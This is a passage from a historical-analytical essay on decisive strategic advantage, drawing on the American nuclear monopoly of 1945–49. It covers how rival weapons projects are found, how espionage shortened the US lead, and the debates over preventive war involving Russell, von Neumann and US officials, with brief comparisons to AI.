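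Rivals can also learn from one another's failures. If the owner bombs a plant, he reveals something about how he found it, and the next government will hide its plant differently. If each discovery lowers the owner's yearly chance of finding the next project by five percentage points, from 30 percent for the first country to 10 percent for the fifth, his chance of catching all five is only 5 percent. Rivals who share technical results can also finish sooner. If the work takes two years instead of four, the owner catches all five about 3 percent of the time, even if his yearly chance stays at 30 percent. But the owner also learns from each case, and he may improve his search faster than his rivals improve their hiding places.

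Independence is the weakest assumption here, as it was for warheads, because analysts who trust a bad method will probably misjudge several projects in the same way. Suppose the owner's methods are equally likely to be good, with a 50 percent chance of discovering each project each year, or poor, with a 10 percent chance, and he doesn't know which. The average is still 30 percent. His chance of catching all five projects improves to about 36 percent, but the chance that all five escape rises from less than one in a thousand to about 6 percent, and he would have no warning that his methods were poor.

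An owner could raise his chances by acting on weaker evidence, but then he would attack innocent people. Suppose there are 200 suspicious sites, of which five are real weapons projects, and each year the owner's analysts flag 30 percent of the real projects and 5 percent of the innocent sites. They would raise one or two correct alarms a year and about ten false ones. The Air Force could tolerate 111 false alarms because it checked the evidence each time. A government that bombed each flagged site would soon give every other country a reason to resist it.

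### Why nuclear projects are easier to find than most

Despite all this, the bomb is easier to police than many other technologies. A country that wants one must obtain plutonium or highly enriched uranium, neither of which can be mined. It needs tons of ore, unusual chemicals, and either reactors or enrichment plants, which for most of the Cold War were enormous. Any of these can reveal the project. In 1947, for example, investigators asked which ordinary German industries used calcium, and how much, and found that a shipment of 30 tons a month far exceeded any innocent need, according to a CIA history.

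Soviet nuclear plants were too large for their locations to stay secret. Bukharin reports that by 1965 American intelligence had correctly identified every Soviet centre that produced plutonium or enriched uranium. Analysts could make a reasonable estimate of how much electricity the enrichment plants used from photographs and studies of the power grid. They had trouble estimating how much enriched uranium the plants produced, because that depended on machinery inside the buildings.

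American analysts also missed a change in how the Soviets enriched uranium. Soviet plants had used gaseous diffusion, which involves pumping uranium gas through thousands of fine barriers and takes a huge amount of power. In 1957 the Soviets started a trial plant that used fast-spinning centrifuges, and by 1964 a full industrial plant was running. That July, the analysts judged significant production by centrifuge unlikely. When Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on the Soviet machines, went home and patented the design in the West, Soviet officials decided not to object, because a complaint would have revealed that they were using it.

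Centrifuge plants need much less space and electricity than the old plants, and some governments, including Iran's, have hidden them underground. But even a centrifuge plant needs uranium, special metals and a building full of precise machinery. If a few people could develop a weapon with ordinary laboratory equipment, searchers couldn't find the project by following ore trains or photographing power lines.

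## Spying, theft and how long a lead lasts

A rival's secret project has to stay hidden only until it matches the owner's technology. A spy in the owner's laboratory can shorten that time.

### The lead an owner needs

A technology that others can copy makes its owner dominant only if the owner finishes exploiting it before the copy is ready:

lead > time to build enough + time to act

How long a lead is enough depends on the plan. The time to act, from the first attack or ultimatum until no rival can resume work, can vary greatly. For artificial intelligence, pimpale asks whether a rogue employee could gain a decisive advantage by controlling a system for a few hours, or whether a military coup would have to hold it for days.

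The American lead lasted 49 months, from the first American test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. The stockpile reached the air staff's minimum of 123 bombs only in 1949, at least 41 months after the first American test, which left at most eight months to act. The western Allies had needed eleven months to get from the Normandy beaches to Germany's surrender, with the Red Army fighting on their side. By this measure, the United States did not meet the condition. If it had built the seven bombs a month that Groves had expected, it would have had 123 by early 1947, with about 30 months left.

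This calculation is rough. One Soviet bomb did not cancel the American advantage, so an owner might reasonably count its lead as lasting until its rival has enough bombs to do serious damage, which would add about two years. A war might also lengthen the lead by disrupting the rival's project. But the owner has to plan without knowing how long its lead will last. Groves, for example, thought the American lead would last twenty years.

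A lead is the delay before a rival starts in earnest plus the time the rival then needs. Stalin ordered a crash programme on 20 August 1945, five weeks after the first American test, and his scientists took another 48 months to test a bomb. Nearly all of the American lead was therefore time the Soviets spent working on the bomb, and spies could shorten it only by speeding up that work.

### What the spies passed on

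The first important theft was from Britain. In July 1941 a committee of British physicists reported that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. John Cairncross, a British official spying for the Soviet Union, passed on the report, which reached Moscow in October. David Holloway, the Stanford historian who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, describes what followed in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the report was a trap. Kurchatov, the physicist who later ran the Soviet project, did not see it for another year.

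Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets more than any other spy. He told them that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of nuclear material into another, those neutrons would start the reaction too early and waste most of the energy. The Americans had worked on a plutonium gun for more than a year before they discovered this in 1944. Soviet physicists learned it before they had any plutonium to test. In June 1945 Fuchs also handed over a detailed description of the bomb later dropped on Nagasaki.

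Theodore Hall, who turned 19 in October 1944, was the youngest physicist at Los Alamos. He worked on implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium with explosives that was used in the Fat Man bomb. That autumn he approached Soviet intelligence and told them about implosion, probably some months before Fuchs's fuller account arrived. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, made parts for the moulds in which technicians cast the explosive charges, and he supplied the Soviets with sketches of the moulds and a crude drawing of the bomb.

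Greenglass had little scientific training, and his drawings were worth far less than Fuchs's report, but the best-known claim about atomic espionage comes from his part of the case. In 1951 Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Greenglass's sister, Ethel Rosenberg, and her husband Julius to death. He said they had given the Russians the bomb years before the best American scientists expected, and so helped cause the Korean War. Brow (2017), in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage*, quotes this speech to summarize the harm espionage did to the United States, though the speech describes Fuchs's spying much better than the Rosenbergs'.

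Having several sources also helped Beria, who feared disinformation, because spies who did not know about one another were unlikely to make up the same story. A large project also gives a rival more chances to recruit someone. If one person in a thousand is willing to spy, a laboratory with 3,000 employees has about a 95 percent chance of employing at least one such person (1 − 0.999^3,000). An owner that hires more people to build faster may therefore shorten its own lead.

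### How much time the stolen design saved

The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the Nagasaki bomb, though Holloway thinks it was probably not an exact copy. It used the same kind of plutonium core and explosive shell, and exploded with about the same force. Yulii Khariton, the chief designer, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov had copied the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly.

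Copying a stolen design that had already worked saved the Soviet scientists time. It was also safer for them, because Beria distrusted them and they feared what would happen if the test failed. Shortly after the explosion, Beria drove up to a physicist who had watched an American test in 1946 and asked him whether this one had looked the same. In 1951 the Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of its own design.

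Soviet scientists still had to check what was in the stolen papers. Kurchatov could show the papers to very few people and could not tell his other colleagues where an answer had come from, so they had to work it out again. Many of them put his good guesses down to scientific intuition. When former intelligence officers claimed the credit for the bomb in the 1990s, the scientists published the secret record. According to History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, they admitted that the intelligence had kept them off false trails but said they had still had many problems to solve.

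Historians' estimates of the time saved are vague. According to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved "months or even years". A recent estimate in History Today is that Fuchs alone saved the Soviet Union six months to two years. On that estimate, the American monopoly might have lasted 55 to 73 months without him.

History Today remarks that the time Fuchs's spying may have saved the Soviet Union seems insignificant beside a nuclear confrontation that lasted decades. But it would have been very significant to an owner trying to exploit a monopoly. The United States had at most eight months between reaching 123 bombs and the Soviet test, and without Fuchs it might have had another two years. Its stockpile was also growing fastest at the end of the monopoly.

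Even so, a stolen design saves time only if the design is holding the project up. Suppose the Soviets could have designed a bomb by 1948 without help but could not have made enough plutonium before 1949. Fuchs's description of the bomb would then have saved them no time, though what he and others reported about plutonium might still have helped. The Soviets had the design in 1945, but they missed Kurchatov's original target of 1947 by two years.

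### Uranium as the bottleneck

Much of that delay came from obtaining uranium and turning it into plutonium. In August 1945, Holloway says, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. It had hardly looked for ore at home, and the old Czechoslovak mine at Jáchymov would not yield much. A team that included Khariton had searched Germany that May and found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in the town of Neustadt. Kurchatov reckoned that this find saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Some estimates of the time Fuchs saved are also a year, but the time saved on the reactor may not have brought the bomb forward by as much.

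Groves tried to keep uranium ore from the Soviets. He had a German uranium plant near Berlin bombed, and American troops removed about 1,000 tons of uranium oxide from an area that was about to become part of the Soviet zone. In December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 percent of the world's uranium and thorium. The next year the Soviets found large deposits in the Erzgebirge, the mountains between East Germany and Czechoslovakia.

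By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet project. About half were mining or prospecting for uranium, including some 200,000 in eastern Europe. Prisoners worked the Central Asian deposits, and a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that very few were ever freed. Groves's policy probably cost the Soviets time, but it could not have worked for long, because uranium is fairly common and until then few people had had a reason to look for it.

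### The secrets that were already out

Soviet physicists knew a good deal before any spy helped them. In 1941 Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich calculated that about ten kilograms of the right kind of uranium would sustain an explosive chain reaction. They started from a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Birmingham, who later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it. Peierls and Otto Frisch used the same paper for the secret memorandum that led to the British committee. The memorandum had practical consequences much sooner than the Soviet calculation, because the German invasion stopped the Soviet work.

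The most valuable information was that the bomb worked, and the United States revealed that at Hiroshima. Soviet agents had already reported what the Americans were building and that a test was due in July 1945, with an expected yield of 5 kilotons. Stalin probably heard about the planned test just before he met Truman at Potsdam. But in May 1945 the Soviet project probably employed no more than a thousand people, and Kurchatov and Beria were asking for only 400 more at its main laboratory. Stalin did not fund the project on a large scale until he had seen what a bomb could do. Two weeks after Hiroshima he made it his government's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told Kurchatov to spare no expense.

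On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government also published an official account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth. The Smyth Report described the reactors that made plutonium and the rival methods of enriching uranium, and showed that several of them had worked. It left out implosion and the design of the bombs. Groves hoped that if scientists were told clearly what they could discuss, they would keep quiet about the rest. In early 1946 a Soviet publisher printed 30,000 copies of a translation.

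For the Soviets, the Smyth Report had an advantage over stolen papers because Kurchatov could let everyone read it. An engineer without clearance to see Fuchs's material could learn from the report that graphite reactors produced plutonium in quantity. The first printing also mentioned that waste products could choke a reactor. The next edition omitted this, so anyone who compared the two could see what the Americans regretted printing. The report did not explain how to make an explosive shell collapse evenly, which the Soviets learned from their spies and their own experiments. Nobody can say how many months the report saved them.

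### The Franck Report's forecast

Scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory predicted much of this on 11 June 1945, before the first nuclear test. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could protect the United States for only a few years, because British scientists already knew almost everything except the engineering, and Russian scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940 and could retrace the American steps. The scientists also rejected the idea of cornering the world's uranium, because the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the Earth's land and was very likely to have large deposits.

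The Franck Report estimated that, after the first demonstration of the bomb, other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight or ten to draw even. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years and three weeks after Hiroshima. The longer forecast is harder to judge because, by November 1955, ten years after the war, the Soviet Union had tested a modern hydrogen bomb but had only about a twelfth as many warheads as the United States. It didn't catch up in numbers until the 1970s.

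Franck and colleagues compared this lead with the time the United States needed for its own weapons. They thought a cheaper way of making nuclear explosive would give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years, but a rival would need only three or four to catch up. By these figures, the United States would fail the lead condition if the race began at once. The group preferred international control, but if that was impossible, they wanted to delay revealing the bomb so that other countries would enter the race reluctantly and without knowing that the bomb worked.

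Stalin's behaviour before and after Hiroshima suggests that they were right about the effect of a demonstration. The United States probably could not have delayed one for five years, since Soviet spies would have reported a successful test, and tens of thousands of Americans would have gone on working in secret plants in peacetime. Hiding the bomb would also have limited what the United States could do with its lead, because it could not have used the bomb to threaten anyone.

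### Other races

The atomic bomb is only one case, and leads in other technologies have varied widely. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares several races, including those for fission and fusion bombs, satellites and long-range missiles. The table shows the leads, calculated from the dates of the events.

| Technology and event | First | Second | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
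| Bomb with some fusion fuel, first large test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | about 37 months |
| Satellite in orbit | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Intercontinental missile, first full-range flight | Soviet Union, August 1957 | United States, November 1958 | 15 months |
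| Intercontinental missile, entry into service | United States, autumn 1959 | Soviet Union, around January 1960 | a few months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads, entry into service | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, about 1975 | about 5 years |

The length of a lead, and even who holds it, can depend on which event is used to measure it. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile more than a year before the United States, but the United States put one into service slightly earlier. Brow says the Soviets needed only about nine months to replicate the American hydrogen bomb. But their device of August 1953 yielded 400 kilotons, compared with ten megatons for the American one, and worked on a different principle. They didn't match the American design until 1955.

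The hydrogen bomb is also a useful test of what spying is worth. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviets an account of the design that the Americans were then considering, which did not work. The Americans found one that did in 1951, a year after Britain had arrested him. Only one of the two Soviet groups working on the bomb received the intelligence. The other, which included the physicist Andrei Sakharov, came up with the device that the Soviet Union tested in 1953.

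Holloway thinks that the Soviets discovered the two-stage design themselves. Shortly before the Soviet test in November 1955, Kurchatov and Khariton signed a letter saying they did not know whether the Americans had used the same principle, though they thought so from the size of the American explosions. The Soviet Union therefore matched the hydrogen bomb with little help from spies, and did so faster than it had copied the atomic bomb with a great deal of help. By the 1950s it had the mines, reactors and trained staff it had lacked in 1945, and, as with the atomic bomb, it knew that the weapon could be built.

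Brow compares how long leads lasted in three technologies. In 1940, Britain led Germany in early-warning radar for about nine months. The United States led in atomic weapons until 1949, and in stealth aircraft, which are hard to see on radar, for nearly twenty years. He attributes the differences mainly to how well a country fits a technology into its strategy and to the politics of the time. German radar sets were technically better in 1940, but Britain had connected its radar stations to control rooms that could send fighters where they were needed.

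The three figures measure slightly different things. The atomic lead ended when a rival had the same weapon. Brow ends the stealth lead in 2002, when Chinese and Russian defences seemed able to keep American aircraft at a distance, although neither country yet had a stealth fighter in service. He starts it in the mid-1980s, before the United States had used a stealth aircraft in combat. Counting from the first combat use, in Panama in 1989, would shorten the lead to about twelve years. The Soviet Union, the rival with most reason to respond, also collapsed midway through this period.

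If copying marks the end, however, the stealth lead lasted even longer. The American F-117 entered service in 1983 and China's J-20 in 2017. Secrecy helped at the start because most designers thought stealth was not worth attempting. The range at which a radar detects an aircraft varies with the fourth root of how strongly the aircraft reflects it:

detection range ∝ (radar reflection)^(1/4)

Halving an aircraft's radar reflection shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 16 percent. To shorten that range by 82 percent, a designer must reduce the reflection a thousandfold. Alan Brown, one of the F-117's engineers, said that secrecy denied an adversary "the knowledge that a problem has been solved". The United States had revealed that an atomic bomb could be built when it bombed Hiroshima. It kept its stealth results secret for years, even though its engineers had drawn on a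 paper that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published openly in Moscow in 1962.

### Why some weapons are hard to copy

Political scientists have offered two main explanations of why some military technologies spread slowly. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), on which Brow relies, argues that to adopt an innovation, a country must be able to pay for it and its armed forces must be able to change their habits to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, so few navies have adopted them. Suicide bombing costs little, but established groups with fixed ways of fighting have often been slow to take it up.

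On this theory the atomic bomb is expensive but easy to absorb, because a government can own bombs without reorganising its army. The theory is less good at explaining how quickly the Soviet Union built one. Brow cites an index of military and industrial resources in which the United States had 38 percent of the world total at the end of the war and the Soviet Union had 12 percent in 1946. Brow concludes that countries with very unequal scores cannot compete in technology, but the Soviet Union had a bomb in 1949. Its success depended on how much of a poor country's resources Stalin was prepared to spend on one project.

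Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that modern weapons have become so complex that rivals cannot easily copy them even after stealing the plans. Before the First World War, Germany needed only about three years to match Britain's new battleship, the *Dreadnought*. China has stolen large amounts of data on American fighters, yet has struggled for decades to match them. Engineers and factory workers gain much of the necessary knowledge by making mistakes, and often never write it down.

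Jet engines are the clearest example of a lead that is hard to steal. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2021), Ding and Dafoe report that Chinese firms still lagged behind the leading makers despite government support, because research is costly and the learning curve is steep. A thief with the drawings for a turbine blade still has to learn to cast thousands of blades without flaws. Meanwhile, the original maker gains experience with every engine it builds and may have a better one by the time the copy is ready.

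Horowitz's theory and the Gillis' are compatible, since a rich country may still lack the right experience. The Gillis' argument fits the atomic bomb less well, although in 1945 the bomb was among the most complicated things anyone had made. This is probably partly because a mediocre copy was good enough. A fighter has to beat other fighters, so a slightly worse one may be useless. But a bomb half as powerful as the American one could still have wrecked the centre of New York, so the Soviets did not need to match American quality for deterrence.

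A technology is therefore likely to spread slowly if a poor copy is nearly worthless and a good one takes long practice to make. A lead is also easier to keep if the owner controls a material that is really scarce, which uranium was not, or can use the technology without revealing that it exists. The economic gains from a temporary lead can also pay for further progress, and RAND recently modeled competition in artificial intelligence to examine when those gains would make the lead last.

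Some of these features also slow the owner down. Jet engines are hard to copy for the same reason they are hard to mass-produce, so an owner with a longer lead may also need longer to build enough of them. An owner benefits most from a technology that is very hard to develop the first time but quick to multiply. If what multiplies is information, so does a thief. A cyberweapon, as pimpale points out, requires only a computer. The Soviets needed four more years to build a bomb after Fuchs gave them a description of one, whereas someone who copies a program may be able to run it the same day.

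## Willingness to use the weapon

For 49 months the United States could have attacked the Soviet Union without risking an atomic bomb on any American city, but it never did. Several well-known people thought it should. Their arguments and the government's reasons for refusing help show whether a country more willing to use the same weapon could have dominated the world.

### Whether willingness is part of the advantage

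Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage only by what an actor could do, and treats whether the actor would use it as a separate question. pimpale combines the two, arguing that a plan its owner would never carry out, even in retaliation, can hardly count as an advantage. pimpale's example is a germ that would kill 99 percent of humanity and spare a chosen few who were immune. A terrorist group might accept that result but a democratic government would not, so only the terrorists would gain a decisive advantage from the germ.

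The two definitions agree about the United States in 1948. It had 50 bombs and no way to keep the Red Army out of western Europe, so it probably lacked the ability, whatever President Truman wanted. They disagree about a hypothetical United States that had kept its wartime factories running and owned 500 bombs. On Bostrom's definition, that country might have had a decisive advantage and declined to use it, whereas on pimpale's it had none as long as no president was likely to order the attack. If a president who favoured war then took office, the country would gain a decisive advantage that day without building another bomb. The Soviet Union would in fact have been in more danger from then on, although it sounds odd to gain such an advantage through a change of president.

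Bostrom's separation of ability from willingness is clearer, but it can obscure how much ability depends on earlier willingness. The US nuclear stockpile was small in 1948 partly because US leaders in 1945 were not preparing for a war of conquest.

Willingness to use a weapon also depends on the circumstances. In September 1948 the U.S. National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military policy, decided that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic bombs promptly in a war. The government was therefore prepared to use the bomb if war broke out, though it was not prepared to start one.

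### The case for war before the Soviet bomb

Most people who wanted a preventive war believed that the Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, and that two hostile powers with the bomb would eventually fight. They expected that later war to be far worse than one fought while only the United States had the bomb. They also believed that the United States could win the earlier war and that its victory would last.

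In terms of lives, the argument favours war now if

E < p × L

where E is the number of deaths in the early war, L the number in the later one, and p the chance that the later war happens if nobody acts. Suppose the early war would kill 20 million people and the later one 200 million. War now then saves lives on average if p is above 10 percent. If there is only an even chance that the victory lasts, and otherwise the danger returns in full, p must be above 20 percent.

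John von Neumann, a mathematician who had worked on the atomic bomb and helped to found game theory, apparently thought that p was close to 100 percent. On that assumption, an early war is always better than a later one, and the longer the delay, the worse the war. This reasoning underlies his best-known remark on the subject: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

This quotation is poorly sourced. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, traces it back through a 1990s book on game theory and an earlier biography to an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine of 25 February 1957. Von Neumann had died on 8 February, so he could not correct it. The remark does fit his other statements. In November 1951, for example, he wrote to Lewis Strauss, a former member of the Atomic Energy Commission, that the conflict with the Soviet Union would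 very probably lead to total war. But Blair dated the remark to 1950. If he was right, von Neumann made it after the Soviet Union had tested a bomb, so it is weak evidence of what he would have done while only the United States had one.

James Burnham, a philosopher who had left the Trotskyist movement in 1940, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Struggle for the World* (1947). He argued that civilisation could survive atomic weapons only if a single authority controlled all of them. A world government by consent could do this, but he thought the peoples of the world had too little in common to form one in time. That left a world empire, and only the United States and the Soviet Union were strong enough to build one. He also believed that the Third World War had already begun, in April 1944, when Greek sailors under communist influence mutinied at Alexandria. On this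 view the United States was already at war and had to decide whether to win it while it alone had the bomb.

Orwell reviewed the book that March and complained that Burnham too readily believed that the muddled processes of history happen suddenly and logically. Nine states now have nuclear weapons and civilisation has survived, which is evidence against Burnham's first premise. Von Neumann's estimate of p is harder to judge. The Cold War ended without a nuclear war, so the later war was not certain, but a single peaceful outcome is compatible with a risk of either 5 or 40 percent. By the arithmetic above, that difference could decide whether an early war was worth fighting.

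### Russell's ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifism in the First World War, proposed to threaten war first and fight only if the Soviet Union refused his terms. If q is the chance that it would yield, the condition becomes

(1 − q) × E < p × L

With the same invented death tolls and a 75 percent chance that the Soviet Union would yield, the threat saves lives on average if p is above 2.5 percent. The policy therefore looks much better to someone who expects the threat to work.

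*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) examines more than a dozen public statements Russell made on the subject between 1945 and 1948, and some of his letters. The main ones show how his estimate of q changed.

| Date | Where | What Russell proposed | Whether he thought the Soviets would yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Private letter | An American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but he "should not dream of advocating" it | Not discussed |
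| October 1945 | *Cavalcade* magazine | Invite the Soviet Union into a world confederation, and fight if it finally refuses | No estimate |
| December 1947 | Speech to the Royal Empire Society | An alliance that tells Russia to join or face war | Inclined to think so |
| March 1948 | *The New Leader* | The same threat | "No opinion" |
| May 1948 | Private letter to Walter Marseille | The same threat | Not without war |
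| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School, London | Strengthen the Western alliance; if Russian aggression continues, war soon is better than war later | Not stated directly |
| September 1949 | *The New Leader* | Use the temporary advantage to insist on world government, even to the point of war | Expected them to become more amenable |

The last article appeared on 3 September 1949, the day an American aircraft picked up the first traces of the Soviet bomb.

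Perkins concludes that Russell's public policy up to 1947 was a conditional form of preventive war that he expected to succeed without fighting. Perkins finds one exception, the Marseille letter, in which Russell recommended the threat while expecting a war. The Westminster School talk caused the most trouble. Asked there about Britain's chances in another war, Russell listed three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in": war before the Soviets had the bomb, war afterwards, or submission. He thought the first was clearly the best. The communist *Daily Worker* reported that he had called for atomic war. Nigel Lawson, a pupil who attended the talk and later became Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, also remembered it as a call for an American attack.

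Scholars still disagree about what to call this policy. Blitz argues that Russell threatened war but did not advocate it. He compares Russell to a police officer who mentions the death penalty to get a confession, rather than a prosecutor who asks the court to impose it. Perkins replies that the label matters little if everyone understands the policy. The philosopher Douglas Lackey had objected earlier that the distinction between threatening and advocating war nearly disappears when the ultimatum demands that a state give up its sovereignty. Perkins answers that Russell asked the Soviets to give up only the right to arm and make war, and would have let them keep socialism.

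Lackey's objection is probably stronger than Perkins allows. A government that believed the capitalist powers meant to destroy it was unlikely to see disarmament under their inspection as a small concession. Blitz's comparison also works only while q is high. The officer can drop the subject if the suspect stays silent, but Russell admitted in 1959 that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called", and by May 1948 he already expected the Soviets to call the bluff.

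Russell's later accounts contradicted each other. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". The next year Marseille published the letter, and in a 1959 television interview Russell said that the story was entirely true, that he did not repent of it, and that he had completely forgotten his earlier view. Perkins doubts that he forgot, because the 1953 denial refers readers to a 1951 letter in which Russell had admitted that he once hoped to move the Soviets by threats. Perkins suggests that Russell had forgotten only the Marseille letter and later confessed to the milder policy to draw attention away from it. This is a guess about motive, and Russell may instead have used the words "preventive war" loosely, at first for an unprovoked attack and later for a threat as well.

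Some of Russell's contemporaries thought the conditions made little difference. In November 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his recent statements as incompatible with being its president, according to Bone.

Others who feared a nuclear arms race as much as Russell did rejected the ultimatum. Albert Einstein wanted to invite the Soviet Union into a world government and, if it declined, set one up without it and let it join later. Blitz thinks this would have left the main obstacle in place, since the state most likely to start an arms race would have stayed outside. The American diplomat George Kennan argued in 1947 that the Soviets were in no hurry, because they believed their victory was historically inevitable, and that the United States could contain them patiently. He warned that open threats might put Soviet leaders in a position where they felt unable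 to yield, even if they saw that yielding was sensible. If Kennan was right, the threat itself would have lowered q. Blitz notes that Russell never answered Kennan.

### A general and a Navy secretary in 1950

The best-known public calls for war from inside the American government came in the summer of 1950, two months into the Korean War. On 25 August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the country should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The State Department disowned the speech. A few days later Major General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, told a newspaper that he could break up Russia's five "A-bomb nests" in a week if ordered to.

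*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that Anderson had been teaching the reasoning behind this for years. He assumed that most bombers in a strategic attack would reach their targets, so the only defence was to destroy the enemy's air power before it took off. An official report on the bombing of Japan, written mainly by Anderson, added that an enemy commits an act of war by building a force intended to destroy the United States, so attacking that force first was "defensive action and not aggression".

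The first premise was widely accepted, and Brodie had argued much the same in 1946. Anderson's redefinition of aggression is the problem. If a country may attack anyone who builds a force against it, it may attack almost any rival, and the rival can claim the same right. By Anderson's test, the Soviet Union would have had at least as good a case for bombing American airfields in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

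Anderson's promise to destroy the Soviet atomic plants in a week was doubtful too, because American intelligence had not found all of them. The Air Force chief of staff, General Vandenberg, relieved him of his post. According to Gentile, Brodie wrote to Anderson soon afterwards that the affair had put his view before the country more forcefully than anything else could have.

### How two presidents answered

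Truman had already received a similar proposal in secret. After the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946, a board under the physicist Karl Compton reported that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The board wanted the country to redefine what counts as an act of aggression. The Joint Chiefs put brackets around these passages when they sent the report to the White House. They agreed that the president should consider the change but acknowledged that the decision was political. The secretary of defense, James Forrestal, described a law that would require the president to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. Gentile thinks the word "retaliation" let Forrestal avoid fully endorsing preventive war.

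The board's proposal was partly about pre-emption, which, unlike preventive war, means striking an enemy who is about to attack. *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study released by the Pentagon, argues that much of the distinction is a moral preference for peace and that its critics cannot draw the line clearly either. The line is hard to draw when warning time is short, but it was clear enough in 1947, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to attack with.

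Truman rejected preventive war and wrote in his memoirs that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Perkins nevertheless attributes unconditional preventive war to the Pentagon in these years, citing its secret plans for surprise atomic attacks. In Gentile's more cautious reading, the plans show that officers intended to win a total war by bombing Soviet industry quickly, and many of those officers would have liked to strike first, but preventive war never became policy. Military staffs routinely plan for wars that their governments do not intend to start, so the plans are weak evidence of willingness.

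The fullest official answer is the National Security Council's *NSC 68* of April 1950, a secret review of American strategy drafted mainly by Paul Nitze of the State Department. It compared war with continuing existing policy, isolation and a rapid military build-up, and recommended the build-up. Its military reason for rejecting war was that atomic bombing, though a powerful blow, would not make the Soviet government give up, and the Red Army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The Harmon Report had reached a similar conclusion the year before.

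The other reasons were moral and political. NSC 68 said that Americans would probably support the war once it began, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive". Many people would doubt that the war was just, especially in western Europe and above all after a Soviet occupation. NSC 68 also predicted that the Soviets would kill articulate opponents in any country they occupied, leaving fewer people to help build a decent order afterwards. It concluded that a military victory would bring the United States little closer to winning the ideological conflict. It did allow for pre-emption, saying that American forces should strike first, if possible, when a Soviet attack was already on its way.

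Preventive war remained tempting even after it was rejected on paper. In January 1952, with the Korean War at a stalemate, Truman wrote in his private journal that the proper approach would be a ten-day ultimatum to Moscow, which he never sent. If the Soviets refused, he wrote, the United States would destroy their cities and China's.

*War for Peace* (Buhite and Hamel, 1990) dates the question of an American preventive war to the decade from 1945 to 1955, which ended six years after the American nuclear monopoly did. President Eisenhower took the question more seriously in private than in public. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a bomb with some fusion fuel, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that he feared the cost of staying ahead indefinitely would drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, the government would have to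 consider whether its "duty to future generations" required it to start the war at the best moment it could choose. In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs proposed that Eisenhower consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a real danger.

Eisenhower decided against preventive war. That August he told reporters he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed it. By the end of the year he had approved a policy paper declaring that the United States and its allies "must reject the concept of preventive war".

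### Testing the explanations

Doubt that the attack would work could explain why the United States held back in the first years, when it had few bombs. That doubt should have weakened as the stockpile grew, to about 1,700 bombs by 1954. Officials did discuss an attack more seriously in 1953 and 1954 than in 1947, but they still rejected it, which suggests that doubt was not the main restraint.

By then, however, the Soviet Union could retaliate. The United States came closest to having both a large stockpile and safety from retaliation during a short period around 1949 and 1950. We therefore cannot tell from the record what an American president would have done with a weapon that was both overwhelming and safe to use.

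Fear for western Europe was a strong restraint throughout, because the Red Army could have answered an attack on Moscow by marching west. This fear also explains some of the resistance from allies, though not all of them resisted at first. Winston Churchill's moral objections seem to have grown along with the danger to Britain. In April 1948, as leader of the British opposition, he told the American ambassador that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. Britain was then within reach of the Red Army's bombers but not of atomic bombs. By December 1953, when he was prime minister again and Soviet atomic bombs could reach London, he was much more cautious. Dulles recorded that month that Churchill and his foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, feared American action that would be "morally repellant to most of the world". The action under discussion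 was answering a local attack with atomic weapons, which is a milder step than starting a war.

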